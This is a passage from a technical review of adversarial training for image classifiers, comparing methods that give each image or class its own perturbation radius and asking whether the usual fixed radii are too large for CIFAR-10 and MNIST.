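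2. Otherwise it attacks at $r_i$. If this attack fails, the target is $r_i$, and if it succeeds, the target is $r_i-\gamma$.
3. The new radius is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the target.
4. The network trains on the image as altered by an attack at the new radius. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, it trains on that instead.

For CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ is 1.9 on the scale from 0 to 255, so a radius changes by at most 0.19 per epoch. Suppose an easy image stays at a distance of 14 from the network's decision boundary and a hard one at 7.5. Suppose also that attacks always find the boundary if it is within reach. Both radii start at 8.

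| Epoch | Easy image: attacks | Easy image: new radius | Hard image: attacks | Hard image: new radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails at 9.90 | 8.19 | succeeds at 9.90 and 8.00 | 7.81 |
| 2 | fails at 10.09 | 8.38 | succeeds at 9.71 and 7.81 | 7.62 |
| 3 | fails at 10.28 | 8.57 | succeeds at 9.52 and 7.62 | 7.43 |
| 4 | fails at 10.47 | 8.76 | succeeds at 9.33, fails at 7.43 | 7.43 |
| 5 | fails at 10.66 | 8.95 | succeeds at 9.33, fails at 7.43 | 7.43 |

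The hard image's radius settles just inside the boundary. The easy image's radius grows for 22 epochs and stops at 12.18, because an attack 1.9 larger would succeed. In real training, the boundary also moves. On CIFAR-10, the average radius settled at about 11, with some images well above 8 and others below it.

An image's radius shrinks by 0.19 in every epoch in which the network misclassifies it, so a radius of 8 can fall to zero in about 42 epochs. Training begins with five or ten epochs at a fixed radius of 8, because the network's early predictions are close to random and all radii would otherwise shrink. Without this warm-up, a ResNet-18 was 2.4 points more accurate on unaltered images but 3.1 points less accurate under a 1,000-step attack. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues also kept every radius from falling below 4.

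The adaptive networks had a better combination of accuracy and robustness than networks trained with fixed radii at each whole number from 1 to 8. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, local radii raised a large network's accuracy on unaltered images from 59.6% to 68.8% but lowered its accuracy under the 1,000-step attack from 25.5% to 24.4%.

### Pushing the boundary away

Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, does not demand a particular radius. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the margin $d_\theta(x,y)$ of an example as the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. The objective is

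$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i\in S^{+}}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}+\beta\sum_{j\in S^{-}}J_\theta(x_j,y_j),$$

where $S^{+}$ contains the examples that the network classifies correctly, $S^{-}$ contains the others, $J_\theta$ is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A correctly classified example adds to the objective until its margin reaches the cap $d_{\max}$. A misclassified example has no margin to enlarge, so the network first has to learn its label.

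The shortest successful perturbation changes whenever the network does, which complicates training. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitably small training step that lowers the loss at the nearest misclassified point also increases the margin. In practice, their algorithm runs projected gradient descent at the radius it has stored for the image, then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the predicted label changes. It trains on that point if it is less than $d_{\max}$ from the image, and it also trains on the unaltered image.

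This result explains how a fixed radius can fail on hard examples. If the radius is larger than the margin, the attack ends beyond the boundary, and lowering the loss there may not move the nearest part of the boundary farther from the example. In Ding and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained at a fixed radius of 24/255 reached only 10.9% accuracy on unaltered images, about the same as guessing. MMA with a cap of 32/255 reached 84.4%.

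Much of this failure comes from starting with a large radius, though. Gradually raising a single radius for all images from 0 to 24/255 over 50 epochs restored accuracy on unaltered images to 58.4%. Accuracy under attack at 16/255 was 23.8%, compared with 18.9% for MMA. Gradually increasing a shared radius therefore provides part of the benefit that one might credit to individual radii.

### Softening the label as the radius grows

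In *CAT*, Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) argue that a network should be less certain about an image that an attack has moved a long way. At a boundary between two classes, for example, it should give each a probability of one half. Their customized adversarial training starts every radius at zero. In each epoch, it attacks each image at a radius 0.005 larger than the stored one, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. If the attack fails, the method stores the larger radius, up to a maximum of 8/255; otherwise it keeps the old one. Unlike in instance adaptive training, the radius never falls and never exceeds the usual fixed radius.

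The training label changes together with the radius:

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,r_i)\,y_i+c\,r_i\,u,$$

where $y_i$ puts all the probability on the true class, $u$ is a random set of class probabilities, and $c=10$. An image whose radius has reached 8/255, about 0.031, keeps 69% of its label weight on the true class and spreads 31% at random over all classes. An image with radius zero keeps its original label.

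Adaptive radii and label softening seem to work only in combination. In tests with a smaller network, Cheng and colleagues found that neither alone raised accuracy under attack by much over ordinary adversarial training. Their main results are therefore poor evidence that local radii help on their own.

### The published results and the attacks behind them

The following figures, published between 2018 and 2020, are for CIFAR-10 at a test radius of 8/255. Each row also gives the fixed-radius result its paper used for comparison. Accuracies are percentages.

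| Method | Unaltered | Under attack | Attack | Fixed radius: unaltered, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance adaptive | 91.34 | 46.54 | 1,000 steps, 2 restarts | 86.85, 44.84 |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 10 restarts, plus attacks made on other networks | 85.14, 46.47 |
| Customized, cross-entropy | 93.48 | 61.88 | Carlini–Wagner | 87.30, 50.73 |
| Customized, mixed loss | 89.61 | 71.67 | Carlini–Wagner | 87.30, 50.73 |

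Two other tables in Balaji and colleagues' paper give the instance adaptive network's accuracy on unaltered images as 90.67% instead of 91.34%. The network also lost its advantage under attack when the attacks were computed on a separate copy of the network, scoring 58.2% while the fixed-radius network scored 62.8%.

At 8/255, MMA gains less than one point over ordinary adversarial training, and TRADES, a fixed-radius method, did better. A TRADES network that Ding and colleagues downloaded had 84.92% accuracy on unaltered images and 52.92% under the same attacks. It was also ahead of MMA at 12/255, slightly behind at 16/255 and further behind at 20/255. MMA's advantage is that its robustness extends over a wider range of attack sizes.

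Reruns with similar attacks did not lower the first two results. An MMA network scored 43.90% under Kim and Wang's 100-step attack, compared with the 43.42% that Ding and colleagues reported for a network with identical accuracy on unaltered images. Kim and Wang's rerun of instance adaptive training scored 50.04%, higher than the original. But these attacks all belong to the same family. Croce and Hein introduced a broader test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses, combines two automatically tuned forms of projected gradient descent with two attacks of other kinds. Under AutoAttack, the MMA network in the table scored about 41.4%, almost 6 points below its original figure. The other figures in the table are also upper limits on what the networks would score under AutoAttack.

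Such a test matters most for the customized networks. The cross-entropy version had 73.38% accuracy under projected gradient descent but only 61.88% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows a different loss. Soft labels can flatten the loss around an image, so that an attack finds no clear direction even though a harmful perturbation exists. Cheng and colleagues noticed that training with softened labels helps more against the first attack than against the second, and added a version of the Carlini–Wagner loss to training. The resulting 71.67% therefore measures accuracy under an attack that the training was designed to resist. They also raised the number of attack steps to 500, which lowered accuracy by about 2 points, but taking more steps in a poorly chosen direction does little to test other directions.

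### Radii for whole classes

Recent work sets the radius by class as well as by image. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, study data sets in which a few classes supply most of the examples. Networks trained on such data favour the common classes, and an attacker is free to target the rare ones. Their method, RobustLT, gives class $y$ the radius

$$r_y=(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha\,r\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}},$$

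where $r$ is the usual fixed radius, $P(y)$ is the share of examples in class $y$, and $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the radii differ, and their average over all examples is always $r$. With ten classes whose sizes shrink by a constant factor, a largest class 50 times the size of the smallest, $\alpha=0.3$ and $r=8/255$, the radius is 5.6/255 for the commonest class and 12.9/255 for the rarest. The method also raises all radii gradually from zero early in training.

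A larger radius helps a class because it moves the boundary away from that class. Suppose that two equally common classes follow bell curves on a line, centred at −3 and 3 with standard deviation 1. If both have a radius of 1, attacks move the centres to −2 and 2, and the best boundary stays at 0. If the class at 3 has a radius of 2 and the other a radius of 0, attacks move the centre at 3 to 1 and leave the other at −3, so the best boundary is at −1. On unattacked examples, this shift lowers the error rate of the class at 3 from 0.13% to 0.003% and raises that of the other class from 0.13% to 2.3%.

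Zhou, Yang and Wu prove in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* that, for linear classifiers in many dimensions, raising the radius of the harder or rarer class relative to the other lowers that class's errors and raises the other's, as long as the two classes are not too unequal. When a class contains many hard images, instance adaptive training instead lowers their radii, so the decision boundary tends to move towards them.

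The evidence for RobustLT is fairly strong by the standards of this literature, because it includes tests with AutoAttack. Zhang, Guo and colleagues added it to six existing training methods and tested them on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over all classes.

| Base method | Original | With RobustLT |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 26.15 | 27.49 |
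| AWP | 27.50 | 27.59 |
| RoBal | 28.92 | 31.03 |
| REAT | 27.11 | 29.98 |
| AT-BSL | 34.57 | 37.49 |
| TAET | 27.88 | 29.64 |

The gain for AWP is smaller than the variation between runs, and the other gains are between 1.3 and 2.9 points. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 58.25% to 61.59%. Zhang, Guo and colleagues improved robustness, up to a point, by increasing either $\alpha$ or the length of the gradual start, so both parts of the method contribute. The results are for classes of unequal size, so they do not show that class radii would help on the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-10.

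The formula does not depend on how far apart the classes are. Its square root comes from an analysis of two bell-shaped classes, in which the difference between the two radii that restores balance is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log K}$. When the classes are far apart relative to the radii, the exact difference in the same theorem grows like $\log K$, so the square root is more a design choice than a consequence of the theory.

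Other current methods keep the radius fixed and adapt something else. *SORA* (2026), for example, adjusts the size of the steps that a fast attack takes inside the ball. In its CIFAR-10 results, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.9% to 67.7% as the training radius rose from 4/255 to 16/255, which shows that the choice of a single radius still matters.

### A model's margin and the data's margin

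Instance adaptive, max-margin and customized training all measure the model's margin, which is the distance from an image to the network's current decision boundary. The adaptive losses of Chowdhury and Urner and of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri depend instead on the data's margin, which is the distance from an example to the other class. A badly placed boundary can make the model's margin small where the data's margin is large.

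Suppose that the only training examples are at 0 with label 0 and at 10 with label 1, and that the network switches labels at 8. The examples are far enough apart for both to have a radius of 5. Instance adaptive training instead moves the radius at 10 towards 2 and the radius at 0 towards 8. Attacks on both examples then end near 8 and push the boundary about equally in opposite directions, so it moves little. The example at 10 looks hard only because the network's boundary is close to it, and its small radius helps to keep the boundary there. With a fixed radius of 4, the attack on this example would reach 6 and push the boundary away from 10. Adaptive data augmentation with $c=1/2$ would give both examples a radius of 5.

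MMA avoids this problem if its cap is well chosen. With $d_{\max}=5$, only the example at 10 has a margin below the cap, so training pushes the boundary to 5. With $d_{\max}=10$, the two margins add up to 10 wherever the boundary lies between the examples, so the objective is the same with the boundary at 8 as at 5. The warm-up in instance adaptive training also offers some protection, since the fixed radius can put the boundary in a reasonable place before the radii start to differ.

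It is less clear whether real networks have this problem. Ding and colleagues followed 500 CIFAR-10 training images during training under the $\ell_2$ distance. At the end, 20.4% of the images had margins below 0.05 with MMA, which left them practically unprotected, compared with 37.8% after training at a fixed radius of 2.5. We can't tell from this comparison how many of these images lie close to another class and how many are merely hard for the network to classify.

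Balaji and colleagues offer pictures as evidence that their radii follow the data. The images with small radii tend to look ambiguous, and attacks at 16/255 make them resemble another class, while images with large radii remain recognisable. These are selected examples, so they cannot show how often a clear image gets a small radius. Balaji and colleagues did not report a direct test, which would compare each image's final radius with its distance to the nearest image of another class and check whether images with small radii but distant neighbours are easy to attack.

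When radii are based on distances between examples, a single mislabelled image can shrink the radii of all its neighbours. Radii based on the model's margin can avoid this if the network doesn't memorise the false label, because its decision boundary then stays away from those neighbours.

A small radius can even be desirable. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu, 2023) examines how much people refused something by a classifier, such as a loan, would have to change to be accepted. Training at a large fixed radius pushes the decision boundary away from all applicants, including those who were nearly accepted. Hardy and colleagues found that adaptive training improved robustness with little effect on the size of the change required. But a short distance to the boundary also helps applicants who falsify their applications, and the model's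 margin does not distinguish them from honest applicants.

### Changing the weight instead of the radius

Some methods treat examples differently without changing their radii. Instance reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight. MART, for instance, penalises the difference between a network's outputs on the altered and unaltered image, and multiplies this penalty by one minus the probability that the network gives to the true label of the unaltered image. The weight is 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and 0.7 when it is 30%. MART therefore gives the penalty more weight on hard images, whereas instance adaptive training gives these images smaller radii.

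The three clusters show why a weight cannot replace a radius. At a radius of 2, the lowest robust loss comes from giving up robustness on A, which has half as many examples as B. If errors on A are weighted more than twice as heavily as errors on B, the lowest loss comes from giving up B instead. No choice of weights makes robustness on both possible, but lowering the radius to 0.5 does. Setting a weight to zero also differs from setting a radius to zero, because an example with zero weight may get any label, while one with zero radius must still get the right label when it isn't attacked.

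Adding RobustLT's class radii to AT-BSL, which already corrects its loss for the frequency of each class, raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.9 points. Zhou and colleagues train a second network to choose the direction of each perturbation, which can raise the loss, as usual, or lower it. Lowering the loss weakens the influence of an image whose label is probably wrong.

### Does any of these methods have a consistency guarantee?

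None of the theorems published with these methods shows that the trained network approaches the Bayes classifier or the margin-canonical one as the amount of data grows. Balaji and colleagues call their rule a "simple heuristic" and prove nothing about it. If each radius were exactly the largest perturbation size at which the network still classified the example correctly, and training used the 0/1 loss, every correctly classified example would stay correct within its radius. The loss would then equal the ordinary error rate, so a network with its boundary right beside the data would score as well as one with its boundary halfway between the classes. Any robustness must therefore come from cross-entropy and from the way the radii change during training.

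MMA's theorem concerns one example and one training step. Even with unlimited data, the MMA objective can be lower for an inaccurate classifier than for an accurate one. In the three-cluster example, suppose the cap is 4 and $J_\theta$ equals 1 for every mistake. Any error-free classifier must divide the distance of 1 between A and B, so their margins add up to at most 1 and the average objective is at least 2. A classifier that gives label 0 to everything below 5 mislabels A but has margins of 4 at B and C, so its average objective is $0.2\beta$. For any $\beta$ below 10, this classifier therefore scores better than any error-free one, as it does with a large fixed radius.

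Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on how well a network generalises if it makes no errors on its training set. The bound improves as the margins grow, and it depends most on the smallest ones. (The printed version bounds the network's accuracy, which must be a slip for its error rate.) The bound applies to any such network, regardless of how it was trained, and does not show that customized training finds a good one. The class-radius results of Zhou and colleagues and of Zhang, Guo and colleagues identify optimal classifiers, but only linear ones for two bell-shaped classes.

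## Are the usual fixed radii too large for real data?

Balls of radius $r$ around two differently labelled images can intersect only if the images are less than $2r$ apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens at the usual radii in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a selection of ImageNet photographs in nine classes). For every training and test image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label under the $\ell_\infty$ distance. They repeated the search after giving all the images random labels.

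| Data set | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Average distance, training to training | Smallest distance with random labels, training to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.990 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.479 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.264 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.492 | 0 |

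Yang and colleagues first removed a few images from two of the data sets. The SVHN training set contains one image twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, which would make the smallest distance zero. They left out both copies and a third image involved in an obvious labelling error. In Restricted ImageNet, they left out three images that appear both as a cat and as a dog, and two very noisy ones. No choice of radius lets a classifier get both copies of an image right when their labels differ, but three of SVHN's 73,257 training images are too few to reduce accuracy noticeably.

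### What the distances rule out

In all four data sets, the smallest distance between differently labelled training examples is more than twice the usual radius. For CIFAR-10 this distance is 54/255, so balls around differently labelled examples don't touch until their radius reaches 27/255. For MNIST the corresponding limit is 0.37, which is above even the larger radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

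Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius $r$. This classifier gives each point the label of the nearest class, as the margin-canonical Bayes classifier does. It is robust because an image that an attacker moves by less than $r$ is still nearest to its own class.

Intersecting balls therefore do not explain why adversarial training loses accuracy on these images. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' network had a test accuracy of 93.8% after ordinary training and 83.5% after adversarial training. But the adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of the training images correctly, and about 93% of them under attack, so it fitted nearly all the balls and its accuracy fell on new images. Every new image was at least 0.220 away from the nearest training image of another class, so none lay inside the ball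 of a training image from another class.

Intersecting balls also cannot explain why accuracy was much lower in *SORA*'s results at a training radius of 16/255 and in Ding and colleagues' results at 24/255, because both radii are below 27/255.

### What they leave open

The theorem applies to every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only images in the data sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that any closer pairs must be rare, because none appear between the test and training sets.

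Their experiment with random labels suggests more caution. When CIFAR-10 images were labelled at random, the smallest distance between differently labelled images was 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between the test and training sets. Both are above 0.063, twice the usual radius, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for the randomly labelled training images too, even though no classifier can predict a new image's random label more than a tenth of the time. The average distance to a differently labelled training image is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones, so it barely depends on the labels and mostly reflects how sparsely 50,000 images fill a space of 3,072 dimensions.

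### When people change the label

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked directly for class-changing perturbations. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their algorithm slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes, picked the one closest to the test digit, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

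At a radius of 0.3, the algorithm changed the label of 21% of the digits and the researcher changed 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Everyone agreed on the label of 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, so ordinary disagreement does not explain these changes. The percentages are lower limits on the share of digits whose label can change, since a better search might find more.

A network can be robust at these radii and still mislabel the altered digits. One network provably kept the correct original label throughout the ball of radius 0.4 for at least 87% of test digits, but it agreed with people on 63% of the algorithm's altered digits and 12% of the handmade ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, describes a simple way to get such a result. If a network first turns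 every pixel either black or white, most small changes to pixel values have no effect on it, but an image that people read as a 1 can become identical to one they read as a 4.

Labels can change at 0.3 even though differently labelled training digits are at least 0.737 apart. Two digits are almost 1 apart under the $\ell_\infty$ distance if one has full ink at a pixel that the other leaves blank. But changing each pixel by up to 0.4 can add a new stroke in 40% grey and fade an old one to 60%, which may be enough to make another digit. MNIST contains few such images because its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large data set of such digits might not contain their altered ones. Distances between examples can therefore overstate the distance between classes, both because the sample is small and because the collection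 process excludes images that people could still label.

The evidence for CIFAR-10 is weaker. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people and another in which perturbations of 32/255 could turn one class into another. Balls around training images begin to touch at 27/255, which is above 25/255, so sample distances seem to overstate the gap for CIFAR-10 too. But neither study shows that labels change at 8/255. Balaji and colleagues show a bird that can become a deer at that radius, but it is a selected example.

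These results are a problem for radii based on distances between examples. With $c=1/2$ and the $\ell_\infty$ distance, every CIFAR-10 training image would get a radius of at least 27/255, and the average would be about 61/255. The rule would therefore raise every radius above the usual 8/255, to a size at which an attacker may be able to change what the image shows.

Adversarial training can use a radius large enough to change people's labels without lowering test accuracy much. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary with adversarial training. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, accuracy fell only from 99.37% to 99.16%, although at least a fifth of digits can be altered within that radius so that people label them differently. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255, it fell from 94.38% to 84.38%. Test accuracy on MNIST does not measure the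 harm because the test set does not include the altered digits.

Even a separate radius for each image cannot fully match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 19. Random noise of the same size was invisible, so any $\ell_2$ ball around the photograph that is large enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple.

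### Do margins follow the images or the network?

Distances to other classes vary considerably within each data set. In CIFAR-10, the average distance from an image to the nearest training image with a different label is more than twice the smallest such distance. The distance from an image to a network's decision boundary also varies, but not necessarily with the image's distance to other classes.

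In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated the distance to the decision boundary for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in a range of robust networks. The plotted distances run from zero to about 0.14, more than four times the usual radius of 8/255. The share of images classified correctly everywhere within that radius was 36.9% for a small network with standard adversarial training and 67.7% for one of the best networks. At least 30% of the images therefore had a large enough margin in the better network but not in the small one.

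Since the images were the same, much of this variation must come from the networks. The comparison does not show whether images with short margins in every good network are close to another class. Balaji and colleagues' training gave some images radii below 8/255. Distances between training images cannot explain radii that small, because every CIFAR-10 training image is at least 54/255 away from any training image with a different label.

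### Data, capacity and generalisation

If the radius isn't causing the errors, a shortage of training data might be. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives a lower bound of order $d/n$ on the loss, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of examples. A small sample may therefore not be enough, even when there is a clear gap between classes.

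Experiments with generated images support this explanation. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists results for one large architecture tested at 8/255. Without generated images, it had 85.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 57.1% under AutoAttack. With 100 million generated images, both figures rose at the same test radius, to 88.7% and 66.1%. The second network also trained for ten times as many epochs, so the added images may not account for the whole gain.

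Later networks have reduced the loss further. A 2023 network in Ngnawé and colleagues' comparison is 92.4% accurate on unaltered images and 67.3% accurate under attack at 8/255. It is slightly more accurate on unaltered images than Balaji and colleagues' network with local radii, and much more robust.

Capacity also matters, but probably less for large networks. With a million generated images, moving to a deeper and wider network raised accuracy from 86.0% to 86.9% and accuracy under attack from 60.7% to 63.6%. Yang and colleagues found a larger effect for a small network on MNIST, where TRADES with a strong penalty reached 97.5% accuracy, compared with 99.6% for a bigger network. A large CIFAR-10 network that they trained with access to the test images reached 100% accuracy and 99.99% under attack. Such a network can evidently represent a robust classifier for these images, though learning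 from the training images alone may not produce one.

The gap between training and test accuracy suggests poor generalisation. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, it raised the accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack shrank from 33 points to 8. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and each figure comes from a single run.

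A more recent explanation is that adversarial training puts the decision boundary in the wrong place. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how much attacks changed the outputs of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The outputs changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. Wang and Liu conclude that the network has learned too well to ignore perturbations of the images that were successfully attacked, which keeps the boundary too close to them. They therefore train the outputs to change steadily along the path of the attack, and report better accuracy and robustness. But the measurement alone doesn't establish their explanation, because an image that starts near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it.

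Label noise could still impose a limit that none of these improvements would remove. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues this for data with uncertain labels, where robustness at an input requires correct labels for every example nearby. The measured distances do not rule out such uncertainty, because even random labels can pass the separation test.

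### Keeping the ball and changing the target

Pang and colleagues keep one radius but change what a network should predict inside the ball. Let $p(\cdot\mid z)$ be the true label probabilities at a point $z$ and $p_\theta(\cdot\mid z)$ the network's. Their self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z\in B_r(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid z)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid z)\big)\Big],$$

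where KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. The usual objective has $p(\cdot\mid x)$ in place of $p(\cdot\mid z)$. If the probability of label 1 rises from 0.4 to 0.6 across a ball around an input where it is 0.5, the usual objective pushes the network towards 0.5 throughout. SCORE is zero if the network gives the true probability at every point, so at any radius the true probabilities minimise it.

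Nobody can compute SCORE on real images, because it requires the true probabilities throughout each ball. Pang and colleagues replace KL with a distance $D$ that obeys the triangle inequality and prove that

$$|R-C|\ \le\ R_{\mathrm{SCORE}}\ \le\ R+C,$$

where $R$ is the usual objective with this distance, and $C$ is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within a ball. Reducing $R$ lowers the upper limit on SCORE at first. Once $R$ falls below $C$, however, reducing it further raises the lower limit. The network's outputs are then smoother than the true probabilities, which Pang and colleagues offer as one reason to stop adversarial training early.

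In practice, the training loss uses squared error instead of KL. For a small TRADES network on CIFAR-10, this change and a cap on the loss together raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.6%. The new objective still compares outputs throughout the ball with the original label or the network's output at the original image, so the experiments do not test whether knowing the true probabilities at the other points would help.

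For evaluation, Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label never changes within the ball, which makes the 0/1 version of SCORE identical to the ordinary robust loss. Without this assumption, the 0/1 version would be as hard to satisfy as Chowdhury and Urner's exact loss. If two equally common classes touch at 0.5 and the radius is 0.1, a classifier that switches at 0.5001 fails on about 20% of the balls. Pang and colleagues also accept that a finite training set can still cause a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

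### Tolerating a few bad perturbations

Robey and colleagues keep the ball and allow some errors inside it. Their probabilistic robust loss is

$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\Pr_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta)\neq y\big]>\rho\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is a random perturbation from the ball and $\rho$ is the share of errors they tolerate. In the three-cluster example at a radius of 2, the error-free classifier gives the wrong label to 37.5% of A's ball. If the clusters lay in 100 dimensions, with a flat boundary halfway between A and B, only about 0.5% of each $\ell_2$ ball would lie beyond it. With $\rho=0.01$, the error-free classifier would then pass at both clusters.

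Robey and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers and two bell-shaped classes. For any fixed positive tolerance, the gap between the lowest probabilistic robust loss and the lowest error rate shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the claim for high-dimensional settings without these restrictions. The gap vanishes because the requirement becomes much weaker as the dimension grows. For a flat boundary in 784 dimensions, tolerating errors on 1% of an $\ell_2$ ball is equivalent to requiring full robustness at about 8% of its radius.

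The training method draws random perturbations and concentrates on those with the highest loss. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The middle column is the share of images that the model classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Unaltered images | At least 99% of random perturbations | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
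| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistic | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

Probabilistic training protects against random noise and barely reduces accuracy, but it offers practically no protection against an attacker, who can choose the rare perturbation that works. It also doesn't remove the limits set by label noise. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) derives an upper bound on accuracy under the probabilistic criterion too.

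### An experiment to separate the causes

To test whether a badly chosen radius causes the loss of accuracy, researchers need images whose true label they know throughout every ball. They could generate them with a program that draws shapes and labels them by a fixed rule, and decide how many images lie close to another class. They could then train networks of several sizes on samples of several sizes, using four sets of radii:

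- the usual fixed radius for every image;
- the same radius, reduced wherever necessary to exclude class-changing perturbations;
- these reduced radii, shuffled at random among the images;
- one radius for all images, equal to the average of the reduced radii.

The last two are needed because smaller radii tend to raise accuracy whichever images they are assigned to. If class-changing perturbations are the cause, the correctly placed radii should do better than the shuffled ones, mainly on images near another class. The drop in accuracy at the fixed radius should also persist as the sample and the network grow, like the 8% error rate in the touching-classes example. If the cause is too little data, that drop should shrink with more examples. If the network has too little capacity, its accuracy on attacked training images should be low and should improve with a larger network. If a network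 fits those images but fails on new ones, and dropout helps at the same sample size, the cause is more likely to be how the network generalises.

For CIFAR-10, a human study at 8/255 would be a good start. If perturbations within that radius almost never change the label people give an image, the radius is rarely too large. Any accuracy gained from smaller radii would then come from demanding less robustness on difficult images.
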